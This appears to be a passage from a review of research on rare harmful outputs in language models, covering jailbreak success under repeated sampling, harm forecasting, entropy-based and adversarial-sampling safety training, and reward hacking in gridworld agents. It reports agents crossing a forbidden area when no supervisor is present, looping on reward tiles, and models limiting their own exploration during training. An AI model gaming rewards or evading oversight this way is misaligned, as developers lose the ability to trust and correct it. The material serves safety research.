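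A changed label doesn't always mean a harmful answer. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Raising the temperature didn't make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of answers, possibly because the answers were less coherent.

Much of the instability came from requests where the model's rules are unclear. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% had unstable labels, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Reproducing a song lyric is a much less serious failure than helping with an attack, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the most dangerous requests.

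Larsen also calculated how many attempts a user would need before a model complied. The median was two among the combinations of model and request that fully complied at least once in 20 samples. Because of that condition, the calculated wait could not exceed 20 attempts. A branch with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from 98% of such tests. The study measures how unreliable refusals are on borderline requests, while the 10,000-sample tests can detect much rarer harmful answers.

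### Forecasting harm at deployment scale

Developers can't test a model on as many requests as it will receive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst request in a much larger deployment will be. They measure the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each test request, even if no sampled answer is harmful, then study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

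Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harm that only 1 request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, the method assumes that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where $C$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a harm probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In powers of ten, $-\log Q$ has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

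In the main misuse tests, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't safe enough.

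Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

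The total risk can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If request $i$ has a harm probability $p_i$ and the model answers each of $n$ requests once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 86%. Blocking the few riskiest requests would lower that chance only slightly, because the risk is spread over all 100,000.

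All these forecasts assume that test requests resemble those the model will receive later. This may not hold, because attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The largest deployments in the experiments were also only about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas a real service can handle billions of requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the effect of repeated attempts at the same set of requests, using jailbreaks. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a share $S_n$ of requests has succeeded after $n$ attempts, the predicted share after $N$ attempts is

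$$S_N \approx 1 - (1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have very low chances of success. If half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 80% should succeed within 1,000. Such predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

The formula can't show whether training has removed a harmful branch, because it assumes that every request has some chance of success and so predicts that the share of requests that succeed will approach 100% as attempts increase. If training had removed every harmful answer to a fifth of the requests, the true share would never exceed 80%, and the formula's forecasts for very large numbers of attempts would be too high.

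## Whether sampling more rare behaviour makes a model safer

Training can directly penalise only the unsafe branches it samples. Developers can respond by making the model more confident in its safe answers, which leaves little probability for anything else, or they can do the opposite and deliberately sample bad outputs so that training can penalise them. Experiments give some support to both approaches, under different conditions. Evidence that simply making a model's behaviour more varied improves safety is much weaker, because the effect depends on how the reward scores the new behaviour.

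### Rewarding confident answers

The case for low entropy starts from evidence that harmful answers have higher average token entropy than safe ones. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this difference when they tested four models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts. They argue that it arises because safety training makes a model practise similar refusals many times, while harmful answers remain unfamiliar.

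Harmful answers had higher entropy than safe ones on average, by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations depending on the model, but the two groups overlap. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen harmful answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen safe one only 66% to 76% of the time. Entropy is therefore a poor test of whether a single answer is harmful, but it can still push training in a consistent direction over thousands of answers.

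Shen and colleagues built a training method on this difference, called Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). The reward for an answer is its average token entropy with the sign reversed:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The method needs prompts but no labels, example answers or reward model. For each prompt, the policy samples four answers, and GRPO makes the more confident (lower-entropy) ones more likely. If three answers are refusals with an entropy of 0.48 and the fourth is harmful with an entropy of 1.16, each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and the harmful answer gets −1.73.

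To test the method, Shen and colleagues rewrote 100 harmful requests with 20 jailbreak techniques.

| Model | Entropy of safe answers | Entropy of harmful answers | Attacks resisted before SIRL | Attacks resisted after SIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

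Mathematics and coding scores mostly held steady or rose slightly. For Llama-3.1-8B, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers gave almost as much protection, at 98.2%, but cut the model's score on a conversation test from 50.0 to 31.7. With SIRL, that score was 51.9.

Reversing the reward to favour high entropy had the opposite effect. The share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted fell to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. So raising entropy can make a model less safe. However, the reversed reward also lowered mathematics and coding scores, so the model may have become less competent in general. One judging method counted an attack as resisted only if the answer contained a listed phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", so it would have counted incoherent text as a failure.

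The results also provide little evidence about very rare harmful answers. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each of the 2,000 attack prompts would still resist all of them 82% of the time. SIRL has no special way of finding such answers. If all four answers in a group are refusals, with entropies of 0.46, 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49, the most confident gets an advantage of +1.34 and the least confident gets −1.34. Training keeps concentrating the policy on the most confident refusal, and an unsampled harmful answer loses probability only because that refusal gains it or because the change generalises.

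As training continued, this concentration sometimes made the models refuse harmless questions, and it lowered their mathematics scores after an initial rise. Shen and colleagues therefore stopped training after 30 steps. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.7% of attacks, but its score on a set of reasoning tasks dropped by 5.6 points.

### When the confident answer is harmful

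*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied several rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. It found that all of them sharpen the model's initial distribution, strengthening whatever the model already tends to do. This helps if the model's confident answers are usually correct and fails badly if they aren't. Performance rose and then fell under every method, and the timing of the decline depended more on the starting model than on engineering details.

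In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in safety. They used a method that samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards answers that match it. They trained five small models on mathematics questions mixed with jailbreak prompts, then tested them on other jailbreak prompts from the same set.

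A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model initially gave harmful answers to 22% of the prompts in one set and 82% in another. Training on the first set cut the rate for that set to 10%, and training on the second raised the rate for that set to 94%. The same reward made the model safer or more dangerous depending on which kind of answer was already more common.

The majority did not always win. Two other models also began with mostly harmful answers to the second set, and their share of harmful answers fell from 74% to zero in one and from 90% to 88% in the other. Khattar and colleagues give a likely reason. The program compares answers by their last token, and refusals tend to end alike. If 48 of 64 answers are harmful but end in many different ways, 16 refusals with the same ending can win the vote. Harmful answers with a standard ending would have the same advantage.

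When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreak prompts with harmless instructions, harmful answers to jailbreaks also increased in all three models for which they report this test. They suggest that the training rewarded compliance in general. Adding jailbreak prompts to the mathematics training made the models worse at mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 31.5% accuracy after training on mathematics alone and 18.1% after training on mathematics mixed with one of the jailbreak sets. After entropy collapsed, some models reused stock phrases across unrelated problems, and one frequently wrote that the answer was 0.

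Low entropy makes a model safer only if the policy concentrates on safe behaviour. That is a reasonable assumption for a chat model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests, but less reasonable for an agent. An agent that habitually takes an unsafe shortcut is confident about it, so a reward for confidence would strengthen the habit.

### Searching for bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues take the opposite approach with RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find outputs that the reward model scores badly, then lowers the probability of those outputs in the main model. RePULSe searches for bad answers to prompts it already has, so a developer could combine it with automated red-teaming, which usually searches for prompts that provoke bad answers.

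The second model, called the sampler, learns to imitate a target distribution:

$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the search on outputs that the main model might write. Suppose the main model writes an ordinary answer with reward 2 almost every time and a bad answer with reward −8 once in 10,000 times. With $\kappa = 1$, the reward factor multiplies the odds of the bad answer against the ordinary one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the bad answer makes up 69% of the target.

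One training step works as follows.

1. The sampler writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program gives each answer an importance weight of $\sigma/q$, where $q$ is the sampler's probability of writing it.
3. The program updates the sampler to match the target more closely. The training loss penalises the sampler for missing parts of the target, so that it learns many kinds of bad output instead of repeating one.
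4. The main model writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the reward model scores those too.
5. The program updates the main model using both sets of answers.

The last update moves the main model's parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

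The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, with $b$ as the average reward. The second is the added loss, weighted by $\alpha$, which lowers the probability of whatever the target contains. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Larger values lowered the model's average performance too much, and smaller ones did less to reduce bad outputs.

The earlier two-action example shows why the second term could matter so much. Ordinary training lowers the probability $p$ of a rare unsafe action at a rate of about $2p^2$, partly because the policy seldom samples it. If the sampler finds the unsafe action every time, one factor of $p$ disappears and the added loss lowers $p$ at a rate of about $2\alpha p$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, reducing the probability from 0.1 to one in a million then requires $\tau$ (learning rate times steps) of less than 60, compared with about 500,000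 for ordinary training. This is the best case, because a real sampler will miss some unsafe actions.

Zhao and colleagues also tried using the main model as its own sampler. This brings back the original problem, because the main model writes fewer bad outputs as it improves. Risk-averse training, a related approach, has the same weakness. As *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it maximises the average reward of only the worst fraction of a policy's responses. If that fraction is 1% and a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, harmful answers make up at most 1% of the responses used for training. Training also has to generate and discard the 99% of responses outside that fraction.

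### What RePULSe achieved

In the first test, mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They counted an output as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, mostly swear words. Because the outputs were so short, they calculated the total probability of bad outputs exactly by checking each possible first token, which takes about 50,000 evaluations.

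While standard reinforcement learning stalled, RePULSe kept lowering the probability of bad outputs throughout training and ended at a far lower level. All the methods earned nearly the same average reward, so in this test RePULSe made the model safer without sacrificing reward. A developer who watched only the average reward could not have told the models apart.

The rewards are equal partly because there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, even the policy with the best combined score for reward and drift gives bad outputs some probability, and making them any less likely lowers that score. Zhao and colleagues therefore judged the larger experiments by the trade-off between this score and the frequency of bad outputs.

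| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Typical range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues trained both models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial, and tested them on held-out prompts from the same sources. In the second setting, RePULSe gave a better trade-off than ordinary reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning with extra penalties for low rewards, and the version without a separate sampler. In the first setting, it did so where bad outputs were already least common.

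RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used an automated method to find ten-token additions to ten harmful prompts, then sampled 1,000 answers to each altered prompt. They counted an attack as successful if at least one answer scored below the threshold. RePULSe lowered the success rate in the first setting, and in the second setting when the added loss was stronger. These results are tentative because the test used only ten prompts.

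Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to select outputs to penalise and to judge which test outputs were bad. If it gave a dangerous answer a good score, RePULSe would not search for that answer and the test would not count it as bad. They set strict thresholds to avoid counting nonsense as harm, but this excluded some undesirable answers. The tests used at most 50,000 answers per model, too few to measure extremely rare failures.

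RePULSe samples answers from two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. To compare the methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues gave each one the same number of sampled answers, so the main model received half as many updates under RePULSe. RePULSe still gave the better trade-off, and its advantage grew when all methods made the same number of updates.

That result probably depends on the main model being close to the end of its useful training. The experiments used strong penalties for drift so that the models would converge quickly. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat ordinary training with the same number of passes through the data, but it fell well short of ordinary training with twice as many. If a model is still improving quickly, its developer might do better to use the computation for more ordinary training first.

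It is also unclear whether the method works on large models. The sampler has to keep finding new kinds of bad output while the main model changes. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the starting model is already well trained, because bad outputs are then so rare that the sampler has little to learn from. The safety-tuned models that developers most want to improve would therefore be difficult cases. No one has shown that the method works for agents, whose unsafe episodes may involve dozens of actions. A capable sampler would also be dangerous, because it is built to produce the outputs that developers want to prevent, and someone could steal or leak it.

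### What happens to a newly sampled branch

RePULSe finds low-reward outputs and always penalises them. Higher temperatures, entropy bonuses and looser clipping are undirected, because they raise the probability of many unlikely outputs without regard to safety. They are also inefficient at finding a particular unsafe branch. If undirected exploration makes a 1-in-10,000 branch ten times as common, 98% of groups of 16 rollouts still don't contain it.

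Sampling a rare unsafe behaviour more often makes a model safer only if the reward discourages that behaviour. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a forum post, points out that exploration determines which behaviours the reward evaluates. In coding, for example, a sound program and a hack that merely passes the tests can earn the same reward. Sampling the hack more often under such a reward gives training more chances to reinforce it.

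The two-action equation shows the size of this effect. If the unsafe action earns a reward of 1 and the safe one earns 0, the equation keeps its form but changes sign, so the unsafe action becomes more common. Its probability reaches 50% at a $\tau$ of about 510 if it starts at 0.001, and at about 54 if it starts at 0.01. Exploration that makes the unsafe action ten times as common at the start therefore lets a flawed reward bring it to 50% about nine times sooner. With a correct reward, the same exploration would speed up the penalty instead.

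Some training methods increase this risk by selecting extreme results. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares GRPO with an earlier set-up that generated 160 rollouts, one per prompt, and trained on only the best ten and the worst ten. If a harmful strategy appears in 1% of rollouts and always scores highest, it would appear on average 1.6 times in 160 rollouts and make up 16% of the ten that training reinforces. According to the paper, a model trained with GRPO can reinforce only what it consistently generates, so its earlier safety training filters exploration. In that situation, a narrow policy protects the model from a reward that favours harmful behaviour.

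Training can reinforce bad outputs if it compares them only with each other, even when the reward ranks them correctly. Zhao and colleagues found this in an early version of RePULSe, which compared each low-reward sample with the average of the other low-reward samples. If two bad answers have rewards of −8 and −6, the average is −7, so training makes the second more likely because its reward is above average. The main model soon learned to write bad answers that were not quite the worst. Comparing the samples with the average reward of the main model's normal answers avoided the problem, and so did the simpler loss that Zhao and colleagues finally chose.

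Ordinary GRPO makes the same kind of comparison when every rollout in a group is unsafe but some score higher than others. This could easily happen if a developer trains on prompts chosen because they reliably provoke unsafe behaviour. Sampling more unsafe rollouts would then reinforce the milder ones, unless the group also contained a safe rollout with a higher score.

### Unsafe shortcuts in gridworlds

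Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied what agents do when the reward is flawed. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, so that a language model could read a map as text and choose moves. In some of these environments, the agent trains on an *observed* reward, while a *hidden* reward measures whether it behaved as the designer intended.

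In Absent Supervisor, the shorter route crosses a forbidden area, and crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns observed reward for entering tiles marked with arrows, so it can also earn reward by stepping on and off one tile.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four. Before training, all the models scored badly on both measures, with no such gap between the two measures. The table gives approximate results for the two largest models. The 14-billion-parameter runs in these two environments ended before fully converging.

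| Environment and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 |

The agents found the shortcuts early and settled on them. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration, in which the models were competent enough to go straight for the nearest reward and so never discovered the safe alternatives.

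Their results suggest that the reward was at least as much to blame. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model had already reached the maximum observed reward of about 40, so finding a safer route could not have earned it much more. In Boat Race, a much larger Qwen model completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden reward was 48, but its observed reward was only 24, barely more than the 22 that the trained agents earned from the shortcut. (Çağatan and Zhao list an observed maximum of about 50, but they estimated it from the original gridworlds and used shorter episodes.) An agent that tried both strategies would have had little reason to prefer the intended one.

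Exploration matters more when the reward is correct. In Island Navigation, the observed and hidden rewards are the same, and the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. Most models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode quickly and avoided the small penalty for each extra step. But in one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum of 45. A policy that samples the safe route often enough can learn that it is better here. In another environment where the two rewards match, and where the map changes between training and testing, training improved performance at all model sizes.

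Çağatan and Zhao then tried to make the agents explore. In Absent Supervisor, they prompted the model to consider unexplored areas and to question whether the obvious move was best. Its behaviour was more varied at first, but the prompt only delayed the same unsafe policy, which the model settled on once it found the shortcut. Showing the model ten previous steps instead of two made no difference, and neither did a training method that assigned credit to individual steps.

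Entropy bonuses did no better. With a coefficient of 0.01, the agents settled on the same shortcuts. With 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and the reward fluctuated widely at large negative values. Entropy bonuses are similarly hard to tune in mathematics training. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as outputs get longer, because over thousands of tokens a bonus directs a growing share of exploration away from sensible reasoning.

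More random tokens also don't easily produce a different plan. Suppose a safe route requires eight unusual moves in a row and the agent makes each with a probability of 10%. It completes the route once in 100 million episodes. Doubling the probability of every move raises this only to about once in 390,000 and adds mistakes elsewhere. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that agents need to commit to an alternative course for many steps, which token-level entropy does little to encourage.

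Developers also can't assume that a model will explore as much as its training settings allow. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models can be made to limit their own exploration during training.
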